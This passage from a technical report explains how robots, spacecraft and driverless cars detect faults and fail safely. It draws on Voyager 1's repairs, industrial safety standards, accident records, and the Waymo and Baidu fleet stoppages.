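Here *w*ᵢ is the current weight of fault *i*, and the inner sum covers all the other faults. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of predicted results are. For two bell curves with the same spread, it is half the square of the distance between them in standard deviations, so curves two standard deviations apart score 2 and identical curves score 0. The best turn is therefore one after which the most likely fault would look different from a healthy camera and from every other fault. The penalty discourages turns that take the spacecraft too far from its planned course. There are too many sequences of turns to try them all, so the software uses a search method that spends most of its time on the promising ones.

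Han and colleagues compared four methods on a severe and a mild version of each fault: fixed thresholds, and their own method with no deliberate turns, with random turns and with chosen turns. All four identified the severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the method with chosen turns correctly diagnosed the mild ones. Without deliberate turns, their method missed the mild rotation fault, and random turns gave worse results than chosen ones.

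These results support active testing for faults too small to identify in normal operation, but the test conditions favoured the method. The test assumed that only one fault was present at a time and that it was one of the three listed. Because the three weights always add up to one, a fourth kind of fault would still have made one of the listed faults look the most likely. The predictions and the test faults also both came from simulation, and a real camera would differ more from its model.

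Active testing, in which a robot changes its movement to check for a fault, is not always possible. A spacecraft circling an asteroid can usually spare a few seconds to turn, but a car in heavy traffic cannot swerve to check whether its camera is dirty. Han and colleagues provide a version of the test without deliberate turns for cases where changing the robot's movement would be undesirable.

### Physical models and learned detectors

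With a physical model, an engineer can see the reason for each alarm, such as 5 newton-metres more torque than lifting a box should require. Such a model works only for parts whose behaviour can be written as equations. Engineers can use a learned detector to look for faults too complicated for equations, but it needs examples and may fail on data unlike its training data.

Many recent methods combine physics with machine learning. Garcia and colleagues' method calculates the residuals with physics and interprets them with a neural network, so their comparison of different versions shows how much each part contributes. Changing only the residual raised accuracy from 82% to 97%. The form of the network's input could matter even more. The power residual gave 85% when the network saw how its frequencies changed over time, but only 50% when it saw the average frequencies for the whole run, because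 averaging had removed information that the network could not recover.

Small measurement errors made the networks much worse at telling faults apart. Garcia and colleagues trained the networks on perfect measurements, then added random errors to the recorded data. With the momentum observer, the network correctly identified 98% of weak motors before the errors were added, but only 44% with position errors of 0.01 degrees. It still detected nearly all the faults but mistook most of the weak motors for stiff joints.

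Noise in the speed measurements caused more errors. When it equalled 1% of each joint's typical speed, the network with the power residual raised a false alarm in 99% of healthy runs, while the one with the momentum observer missed 95% of all faults. With ten times as much noise, the momentum observer's network classified every run as healthy and the energy observer's network classified every run as vibrating. Both were right 25% of the time, because the test contained equal numbers of four conditions, even though one never raised an alarm and the other always did. Training on noisy data would probably help, but Garcia and colleagues did not try it, and they have not tested the method on a physical arm. Their networks also classify whole ten-second movements, so a diagnosis comes only after the movement has ended.

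Detectors based on large language models are meant to catch faults that are hard to describe with equations. For example, a robot may grip a part correctly but place it in the wrong bin. Chen and colleagues call this a task-level fault, because every movement succeeded but the task failed. A torque residual would not reveal it. In the systems they review, a language model writes conditions that should hold during each step, such as "robot holding cup", and a model that can interpret images checks them. These conditions substitute for the missing specification, but the models can write a bad condition or misjudge whether a good one holds.

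Large AI models can be slow. Chen and colleagues cite a planning time of 15.4 seconds for a system based on GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI, and 2.9 seconds for one based on a much smaller model. These times cover planning what to do next but not detecting the fault, and a robot must do both before it can recover. Their own system reduces each camera view to a list of objects and spatial relations, such as "standing on" or "next to", and looks for changes that should not have happened. In simulation, it cut the total time for detection and recovery by up to 82.6% compared with systems built on large models, and raised the success rate by up to 76%.

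Some newer robots run on a single network, a vision-language-action model, that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The network may not produce a separate list of objects or a planned path that a monitor could inspect. A monitor could instead run the network several times on the same image and raise an alarm if the proposed movements differ widely. This would give false alarms when there are several good ways to do something, such as passing an obstacle on either side, and it would miss errors that the network makes consistently. Checking the result, such as whether a cup is in the gripper, avoids both problems. Chen and colleagues' approach could in principle do this because it examines the scene instead of the network. However, they tested it on robots that follow a sequence of predefined movements, so their results do not show how well it would work with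 a vision-language-action model.

### Voyager 1

Nobody can physically inspect Voyager 1, a robotic spacecraft launched in 1977. Its operator, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), has had to diagnose two serious faults since 2022 using only a radio link.

The first malfunction involved the system that controls Voyager 1's orientation and keeps its antenna pointed at Earth. JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* (2022) describes status reports from this system that looked random or showed states the system could not be in. Taken literally, they suggested that the spacecraft had lost control of its orientation. But the radio signal had not weakened, as it would have if the antenna had turned away from Earth, and no onboard fault protection had reacted. The orientation system therefore seemed to be working, and the fault was probably in how the spacecraft produced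 or sent the reports.

By August, engineers had found why reports from Voyager 1's orientation system were garbled. According to JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA’s Voyager 1* (2022), the system had begun sending them through an onboard computer that had stopped working years earlier, and that computer corrupted them. When the team suspected this, it commanded the system to use the correct computer again. The command carried little risk if the team was wrong, and it also tested the suspicion, which was confirmed when the reports became readable.

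The second fault was worse than the first. On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data, although it still received commands. NASA reported that December that the unit which passes data to the radio transmitter was repeating the same sequence of binary digits. Engineers ruled out other explanations and traced the fault to the flight data subsystem, a computer that packages the data for that unit. They restarted the computer, but the data remained unusable. Since a restart often clears a temporary software error, this result made lasting damage a more likely cause.

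Each test on Voyager 1 was slow because a command took 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft and the response took as long to return. According to *Engineers working to resolve issue with Voyager 1 computer* (2023), the engineers also had to work out how each new command would affect the rest of the spacecraft. Voyager 1 was out of action for 158 days, long enough for at most 84 commands if the engineers waited for each response before sending the next command.

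The breakthrough came from a command the team called a "poke", sent on 1 March 2024. NASA (2024) first described it as a way to get the computer to try different sequences in its software, in case it could get around a corrupted section. Two days later, part of the signal differed from the rest, but it was not in the normal format. The team did not know what it was until an engineer at the Deep Space Network, which runs the radio antennas on Earth, decoded it. It contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* later stated that the poke was meant to obtain this copy, but the earlier account suggests that getting it was at least partly luck.

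The team planned to compare the new copy of the memory with one from before the fault. This works like a residual, with the old copy as the prediction. Some differences are normal, because memory also holds measurements and settings that change in use, but the program code should stay the same unless someone on Earth changes it. The engineers confirmed from the readout that about 3% of the memory was corrupted, and they concluded that a single chip had failed.

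The team could not replace the chip, so they moved the code it had held. No single free space in the memory was large enough for all of it, so they divided the code into sections, stored them in different places and corrected every reference to their old locations (NASA, 2024). On 18 April they sent the first section, which packages data about the spacecraft's own condition. Two days later they received readable status data for the first time in five months, which was strong evidence that the diagnosis was right.

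The engineers made both repairs without knowing the original cause. A high-energy particle may have struck the memory chip, or the chip may have worn out after 46 years, but the code had to move either way. The cause of the 2022 fault mattered more. JPL thought that another onboard computer had probably issued a faulty command that redirected the reports, which would mean that something else on the spacecraft was wrong. The team was still looking for the cause when the reports became readable that August.

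## How industrial robots are designed to fail safely

When an industrial robot arm malfunctions, a factory can stop it first and diagnose the fault later. The arm's safe state, the condition in which it can do no harm after a failure, is usually standstill with the motor power off.

### Fences, force limits and brakes

Most factory arms work behind a fence, and opening the gate cuts the power to the motors. Where people have to work beside a moving arm, designers limit its speed and force so that a collision does little harm. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the arm's speed, so a moving mass of 5 kilograms carries 5.6 joules at 1.5 metres per second but only 0.16 joules at 0.25. These limits assume a blunt arm, and a gripper holding a knife or a sheet of metal can injure someone even at low speed.

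Whether or not a robot is fenced off, its controller has to detect faults, cut the power and hold the joints still. Electromagnets hold the brakes open against springs while the arm works, so the springs close the brakes without any command when the power goes off.

A worn brake can go unnoticed during normal work because the motors hold the arm up. When the power goes off, the arm may sink or drop. Many controllers therefore test the brakes regularly. They close a brake, make the motor push against it with more torque than the heaviest load would exert, and check that the joint does not move. If a brake develops hidden faults at a rate λDU of 1×10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested every *T* hours, the chance that it will fail when needed is about λDU·*T*/2, which is 4.4×10⁻³ with a yearly test and 4×10⁻⁶ with a test every eight hours.

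### How an arm stops

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Stop category | How the arm comes to rest | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and brakes and friction stop the arm | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm down, then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm down and hold it in place | On |

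An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. It relies on the fewest parts, but it wears the brakes, and the arm may leave its planned path because each joint slows at its own rate. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm along its path, then cuts the power. Because this needs a working motor drive, a separate timer cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has stopped. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the arm stops. It suits short pauses, such as when a worker loads a part, provided that a separate monitor cuts the power if the arm moves.

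Modern robot arms usually remove torque from their motors without disconnecting the mains. A drive turns its motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise sequence, thousands of times a second, and a function called safe torque off blocks the signals that switch them. A transistor that sticks on cannot produce that sequence by itself, so the motor cannot keep turning. If two stuck on at once, a motor with four pairs of magnetic poles could jump by up to 45 degrees, which a 100-to-1 gearbox would reduce to less than half a degree at the joint. Safe torque off leaves dangerous voltages in the drive, so an electrician still has to disconnect the mains before working on it.

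An emergency stop button normally has two contacts in separate circuits, and either circuit can stop the arm. Current flows through both while the arm runs, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. If one contact welds shut, the other still stops the arm, and a monitoring circuit detects that only one opened and blocks a restart. A short between the two wires could hide such a fault, so many controllers send brief test pulses down each wire at different times. A pulse that arrives on the wrong wire reveals the short.

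### How engineers rate a safety function

ISO 13849-1 is a standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. Engineers use it to give each safety function a performance level from a to e. They first decide which level the function needs. According to boxic24, a supplier of safety sensors, this depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the danger. Engineers then work out which level the design achieves, starting with its architecture. The standard divides architectures into five categories, which are separate from the stop categories.

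| Architecture category | Structure | Effect of one fault |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable parts | The function may be lost |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | The function may be lost, but this is less likely |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | The function may be lost until the next test |
| 3 | Usually two channels | The function survives, but some faults stay hidden and can add up |
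| 4 | Usually two channels with thorough checks | The function survives, and checks find the fault in time or further faults do no harm |

The next figure is the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel. At a constant failure rate, about 18% of channels with a mean of 100 years would fail dangerously within 20 years. Another figure is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. Keyence's *PL Parameters* classifies coverage below 60% as none, 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. The scanner and relay with 90% coverage would only just qualify as medium.

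Designs in categories 2 to 4 also need protection against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once. Engineers award points for measures such as separating cables or using different technologies, and a design needs at least 65 points out of 100. Scoring a design is easier than measuring how often its channels fail together, but the score comes from a checklist, not from evidence about the particular machine.

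IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists the failure rates that define each level. The last column converts these rates into dangerous failures per year among 1,000 robots running continuously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 88 to 876 |
| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 26 to 88 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 9 to 26 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 to 9 |
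| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 to 0.9 |

A single channel without automatic checks cannot be rated above level c. The standard lets engineers claim no better than one failure in 100 years for such a channel, which is 1 ÷ (100 × 8,760), or 1.14×10⁻⁶ per hour. Higher levels need automatic checks, a second channel or both. The arithmetic for two channels is harder because it depends on which part fails first and whether a check finds the failure before the other part fails. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) covers ways to calculate this with Markov models, which track a system as it moves between working and failed states.

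A safety function with a high performance level is likely to work as designed, but the design may still leave people unprotected. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a death at an Australian fertiliser factory, where someone had added a gate to the fence around a robot that stacked goods on pallets. People could squeeze through a gap in the fence without triggering any safety device. A worker inside accidentally activated a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against steel rollers. A switch on the gate would not have detected him, even if it met performance level e.

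### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

ISO 13849-1 applies to machines in general, while ISO 10218 sets safety requirements for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) calls an "incomplete machine" because it does not yet have a task. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tools and fences around the arm.

The 2011 edition set performance level d with a category 3 architecture as the default for most safety functions. The February 2025 edition is more specific. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which gives a robot manufacturer's view, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions where the old one required only a few, and every manufacturer has gaps to close. Robots built to the old edition may therefore lack functions that the new edition requires.

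ANSI, the American standards institute, lists further changes to the standard. Robots now fall into Class I or Class II, with different requirements for the reliability of their safety functions. The standard includes a test of the maximum force of Class I robots, which suggests this class is for machines too weak to do much harm. It also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, since an intruder who changes a speed limit could disable a protection without breaking any part.

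According to The Robot Report, the new edition also includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate document. It also includes guidance on grippers and on loading parts by hand, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. Part 1 does not apply to consumer, medical or military robots, or to service robots that the public can approach.

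### Two encoders on one joint

Suppose the cup-picking arm has two encoders on its shoulder, one on the motor and one on the joint. The motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, so the safety controller divides the motor's angle by 100 and compares the result with the joint's angle. Even when both encoders work properly, play and flexing in the gearbox make the two values differ by a few tenths of a degree. The designers therefore set a limit of 1 degree, and a larger difference triggers a category 1 stop. If the joint encoder slips by 3 degrees, the next comparison detects it.

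The clamp might instead fail completely, so that the joint encoder stops turning while the arm swings. The hand is 1 metre from the shoulder and moves at 1.5 metres per second. It travels three distances before it stands still:

- The readings take 12 milliseconds to drift 1 degree apart, and the hand moves 1.7 centimetres. This distance is the limit in radians times the reach, so it is the same at any speed.
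- The electronics take another 30 milliseconds to respond, which adds 4.5 centimetres.
- The motors slow the hand at 5 metres per second squared, which takes *v*²/2*a*, or 22.5 centimetres.

The hand travels about 29 centimetres in total before it stops. At 0.25 metres per second it would travel 3 centimetres, which is one reason ISO 10218 limits the arm to that speed when someone stands inside the fence to program it. In a category 0 stop, the hand would coast another 15 centimetres if the brakes took a tenth of a second to grip.

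The worst case is a category 1 stop in which the drive fails to slow the arm. If the timer cuts the power after 0.4 seconds, a hand moving at a full speed of 1.5 metres per second travels 60 centimetres first. A monitor that checks whether the arm is slowing as planned can cut the power much sooner.

Engineers use the same figures to decide how far from the danger to place a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when someone breaks one. The arm takes 0.33 seconds to respond and brake, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 53 centimetres in that time. The curtain has to be at least that far away, plus an allowance for a person's outstretched arm.

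The safety controller does not have to distinguish an encoder fault from a gearbox fault, because stopping is the right response to both.

### What the two encoders miss

Comparing the readings of a joint's two encoders can miss some faults. A slip of 0.8 degrees is below the allowed difference, but it moves a hand one metre from the joint by 1.4 centimetres. If one encoder freezes, its reading still matches the other's until the joint moves. If a technician sets both encoders to the same wrong zero, their readings match at every position.

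Comparing the readings of two encoders can reveal faults only in the parts between them. If the forearm slips on its mounting or a collision bends the gripper, both encoders still read correctly even though the hand is in the wrong place. Designs with both encoders on the motor cannot detect a broken gearbox either. An encoder on the joint can detect one, but the brake is often on the motor, in which case it can no longer hold the arm.

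The encoders that measure a robot's joint positions do not detect a dropped load. If the gripper releases a box at a height of 1.5 metres while moving horizontally at 1.5 metres per second, the box falls for 0.55 seconds and lands about 80 centimetres farther on. Cutting the power can cause a drop if the gripper needs power to hold its load. To prevent this, designers can use a spring to keep the gripper closed or, in a suction gripper, a valve that traps the vacuum for a while.

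Both encoders also agree when a sound arm carries out its program with a person in the way.

### What accident records show

Injury records suggest that people are more often hurt by a working robot when its normal work is interrupted than by a broken part. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-four happened during maintenance. The records name the task in 17 of those 24 cases, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

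The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Better records may explain part of the increase, because the space for describing each death grew considerably in 2011.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) comes closest to counting component failures. It classifies 369 Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019 by direct cause. Access to dangerous places accounted for 148 (40%), while only 26 (7%) fell under a category that combines breakdowns with faulty repairs. Another 35 were classed as "maloperation", which seems to cover both workers' mistakes and robot malfunctions. A further 42 were classed as unsafe conditions, which the paper does not break down. Even if component failure caused all 103 accidents in these last three categories, its share would be 28%.

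These figures understate how often accidents begin with a fault. For example, a sensor fails and the arm stops, then a worker climbs in to look at it and is hurt when it restarts. The record may list the cause as access to a dangerous place. Lee and colleagues attribute many such entries to stress and tight deadlines, but they inferred this from accident reports and did not interview the people who were hurt.

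*재해사례연구 기계분야*, a Korean case report, describes a 2002 accident in which a robot feeding a press had stopped and a worker went in to check a sensor with the power still on. The robot suddenly moved and killed him. In September 2026, a worker died after a robot crushed him at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports that staff had stopped the robot because of a problem, dealt with it, told everyone to leave, and restarted the robot without noticing that he was still inside. Police are still investigating.

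Less serious injuries are more varied. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) examined 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. At least 19% involved a robot that was powered off, and about a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts. Safe torque off does not prevent these injuries. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped, but they had no count of robots or hours worked, so they could not tell whether the risk per robot fell.

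*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 severe accidents in the United States from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which mainly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The study recommends protective systems that can detect a single hand or foot, since a sensor designed to detect a whole person may miss fingers.

### The death in South Gyeongsang

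On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, in South Korea's South Gyeongsang province. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether the machine, which lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets, was working properly. The robot's arm gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

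The first reports described a recognition failure. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the sensor had identified the worker as a box. The Korea Times (2023) repeated a report by the Yonhap news agency that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned.

A day later, the police account had changed. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes an unnamed police official who said the incident was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The official said camera footage indicated that the man had moved near the robot while holding a box, which probably triggered the robot. Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine, although police were still checking for defects.

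The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. If the robot used a simple sensor that detects only whether something is in the pick-up position, it never distinguished a man from a box, so it could not have confused them. It would have responded the same way to either, even with every part working. That would be a functional insufficiency if anyone had relied on the sensor to protect people, but a sensor that finds boxes is not normally a safety device.

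The published reports do not explain why the arm could move at working force with someone within reach. Inspectors sometimes need the power on, and a low speed limit and an enabling switch usually protect them. The switch is a hand-held control that stops the arm if the person lets go or squeezes too hard. It is not known whether the plant had such a switch or whether the man was using it. The police do not appear to have published a final finding, so the case is poor evidence for either a malfunction or a worker's mistake.

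### The cost of stopping too often

Stopping a robot at every suspected fault is safe only if the stops are rare. Suppose each of the 20 robots on a line stops needlessly once a week, and every stop halts the whole line for ten minutes. If the line runs one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week, it loses 40 minutes a day, or about 8% of its output. If each robot has a real encoder fault once in 50 years, there are about 2,600 needless stops for every justified one.

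After false alarms, staff will reasonably conclude that the next stop is one too. They may tape over a sensor, fit a spare key into the gate switch so that the gate seems closed, or reach in without stopping the arm. Lee and colleagues found that workers correct errors without a complete stop when the job is repetitive and the deadline is tight. Employers can also want to keep production going. After a worker in Japan lost his right hand in a press (not a robot), the Handa Labour Standards Inspection Office accused a car parts maker of letting staff use the machine while its light-beam guard was broken (*労働安全衛生法違反の疑いで書類送検*, 2025).

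Bypassing a protection even briefly can substantially increase risk. The scanner and relay, tested once a year, had an average probability of 8.8×10⁻⁴ of not working when needed. Switching them off for one eight-hour shift a year adds 8 ÷ 8,760, or 9.1×10⁻⁴, which roughly doubles that probability. The real increase in risk is probably larger, because people tend to bypass a guard when they want to go inside.

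Needless stops are also dangerous, because most of them send somebody into the cell to clear a jam or look for a fault, work that appears often in Layne's records. Letting the two encoders differ by 2 degrees instead of 1 would reduce these stops and add only 1.7 centimetres of travel before the arm stopped, but a slip that moved the hand by almost 3.5 centimetres could go unnoticed indefinitely. Requiring several disagreements in a row has a smaller drawback. At one comparison every 4 milliseconds, waiting for two more would add 1.2 centimetres of travel at full speed and would filter out most brief electrical interference.

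Factories can also make the safe method quicker. A hatch lets workers clear common jams from outside the fence, and a restart button placed where the operator can see the whole cell makes it harder to overlook someone inside. For longer jobs, Layne recommends a complete power shutdown with lockout, in which workers lock the power switch in the off position. If each person who enters fits their own padlock and keeps the key, nobody can restart the robot until everyone has come out.

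## Robots for which stopping is not safe

A factory can switch off a faulty arm because the arm is bolted to the floor and people can keep away from it. A walking robot without power collapses, a drone falls, and a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it.

Suppose a humanoid robot loses power in mid-stride, when its centre of mass is 1 metre above the ground and 10 centimetres ahead of its supporting foot. Even if brakes lock every joint, the robot tips forward like a falling pole. Its centre of mass is 50 centimetres ahead of the foot after about 0.7 seconds, or sooner if the robot was already moving forward. If the robot weighs 50 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 340 joules, roughly 60 times the energy of the 5-kilogram mass moving at 1.5 metres per second in the factory example. If its legs still work, the robot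 can crouch before it cuts the power. With only 0.2 metres left for its centre of mass to fall, it then releases about 98 joules.

A stopped car is dangerous because traffic behind may hit it. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 79 metres to stop. If a van ahead blocks the driver's view and swerves at the last moment, the driver may first see the stopped car from 40 metres away, and will hit it before starting to brake.

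### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot or should not continue its trip needs to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the widely used levels of driving automation, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on what has failed, the car may stop in its lane, pull off the road or drive back to a depot. A level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, must be able to do this without human help, while at level 3 a person has to be ready to take over.

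Koopman objects that the name "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe the condition is. The definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but that risk need not be the lowest available, and J3016 says that safety is outside its scope. The Cruise taxi, for example, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach this condition. The definition also leaves out harm other than crashes, such as an ambulance stuck behind the car. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) is broader, since it refers to "a collision or other loss".

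There are still good reasons to stop. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and a car needs fewer working parts to stop than to cross two lanes of traffic. Engineers can also test whether a car stops, whereas finding the least risky option means comparing hypothetical outcomes. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) calls for a rethink of the minimal risk condition but accepts that slowing or stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash.

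Whether a car with a damaged sensor should stop depends on where it is. Suppose driving on to the next lay-by carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. The car should stop if it is in a quiet street where stopping carries a 1 in 10,000 chance, but drive on if it is on an unlit motorway where stopping carries a 1 in 100 chance.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has proposed a stricter definition (Stanford CIS, 2022), which separates the condition a car can attain from the one people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, nobody could get the car to the roadside, so stopping in the lane meets both standards. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the car can do without them. But the car was still mechanically able to reach the roadside, so Smith would count this as a failure of the driving system, though not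 necessarily one that deserves blame.

Smith argues that level 4 means very little without such a minimum. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, every system that can stop at all meets the definition. He acknowledges a weakness in his proposal, that someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins. A brake motor, for instance, could belong to either.

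A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which no longer implies that the risk is as low as possible. The term does not address whether the car has stopped in a safe place. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend the draft, notes that under the draft companies would have to report a car that fails to reach the condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place.

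### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

When a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out, driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes and added to the congestion.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its plan is safe. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars then waited in streets that were already full.

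A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer. At 25, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. The waiting cars may also block others, which then need help too.

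Smith suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo published its account. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless network, the cars might have rejected staff's advice, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation is closest to the third. Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

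The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but how often they failed is unknown because Waymo gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays. The company paused its service during the power cut, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in groups. It has since begun to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars' own decisions are nearly always right.

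### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer as saying that at least 100 cars had stopped. Police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the taxis from behind.

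One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu's taxi stopped on an elevated ring road and that customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded voice blamed a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. The taxi left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, so it could evidently still drive.

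The police's preliminary finding was "system failure", which covers almost any fault in the cars, the data centre or the link between them. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. An industry source quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) thought that an unexpected event had triggered the cars' safety self-checks. Both could be right, since a lost connection might trigger such a check. A column on the news site iFeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the lost connection as fact but cites no evidence.

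The number of stopped cars is consistent with more than one cause. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so the known stoppages involved perhaps a tenth of them. Many of the others may have been parked, or the connection may have failed only in some areas. A faulty software update that had reached only part of the fleet would look similar from the street. Baidu's records could show which happened. If the connection was lost, every stopped car should have missed messages from the data centre just before it braked, whereas if an update was at fault, the stopped cars should have the same software version and working connections.

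China's regulators responded by suspending new licences for driverless cars in April, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add cars, start new trials or expand to new cities, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped while local authorities investigated. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that regulators had finished reviewing the industry in late June and were gradually issuing licences again. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

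By August, passengers could again order Apollo Go taxis in some outer districts of Wuhan. Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause of the stoppage when the licences resumed. Baidu had still not done so by early September, according to FintecDaily, and no official explanation appears to have followed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company has fixed the fault.

### How a fleet can fail when every car follows its rules

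Stopping after a lost connection is a reasonable rule for a single car. Suppose each of 1,000 cars loses its connection 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one car is stationary at any moment, and ten or more are stationary at once only about one nine-millionth of the time. If all the cars depend on the same data centre, however, a single fault there can stop all 1,000. Testing one car would not reveal this common-cause failure, because the car would stop as its designers intended.

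Recovery also takes longer when many cars stop together. If ten crews each need 15 minutes to move a car, they can clear one stranded car in 15 minutes and 100 cars in two and a half hours, plus travel time. Traffic jams may delay the crews further.

One remedy is to let the car finish a short, safe manoeuvre on its own. Zhu said the taxis in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. According to the iFeng column, a Chinese standard drafted in June 2026 requires a car's onboard system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance. The rule would address a lost connection, which may or may not be what happened in Wuhan. It would help less with a faulty update, which might damage the onboard system itself.

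People on the street can easily misread such a stoppage. A driver who sees a taxi with its hazard lights flashing will probably assume it has broken down, when it may be working normally and waiting for a message. Someone who sees dozens stop within minutes may suspect an attack or a coordinated protest, although the cars can all stop without communicating with one another. The iFeng column says the cars went on "strike" (罢工), a common figure of speech in both Chinese and English for machines that stop working. Even passengers received conflicting information. One saw an on-screen message about an abnormality in the driving system, and a staff member then told him over the phone that the network had failed.

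### Continuing with a fault

Fault-tolerant control keeps a machine working after a fault, usually with reduced performance. The simplest method is to fit more actuators than the machine needs. A drone with six rotors can lose one and stay level by switching off the opposite rotor. Each of the remaining four carries a quarter of the weight instead of a sixth, so it must produce 50% more thrust. In hovering flight, the power a rotor needs rises with thrust to the power of 1.5, so the drone as a whole uses about 22% more power. It can fly home if its motors can produce the extra thrust and the battery is not nearly empty.

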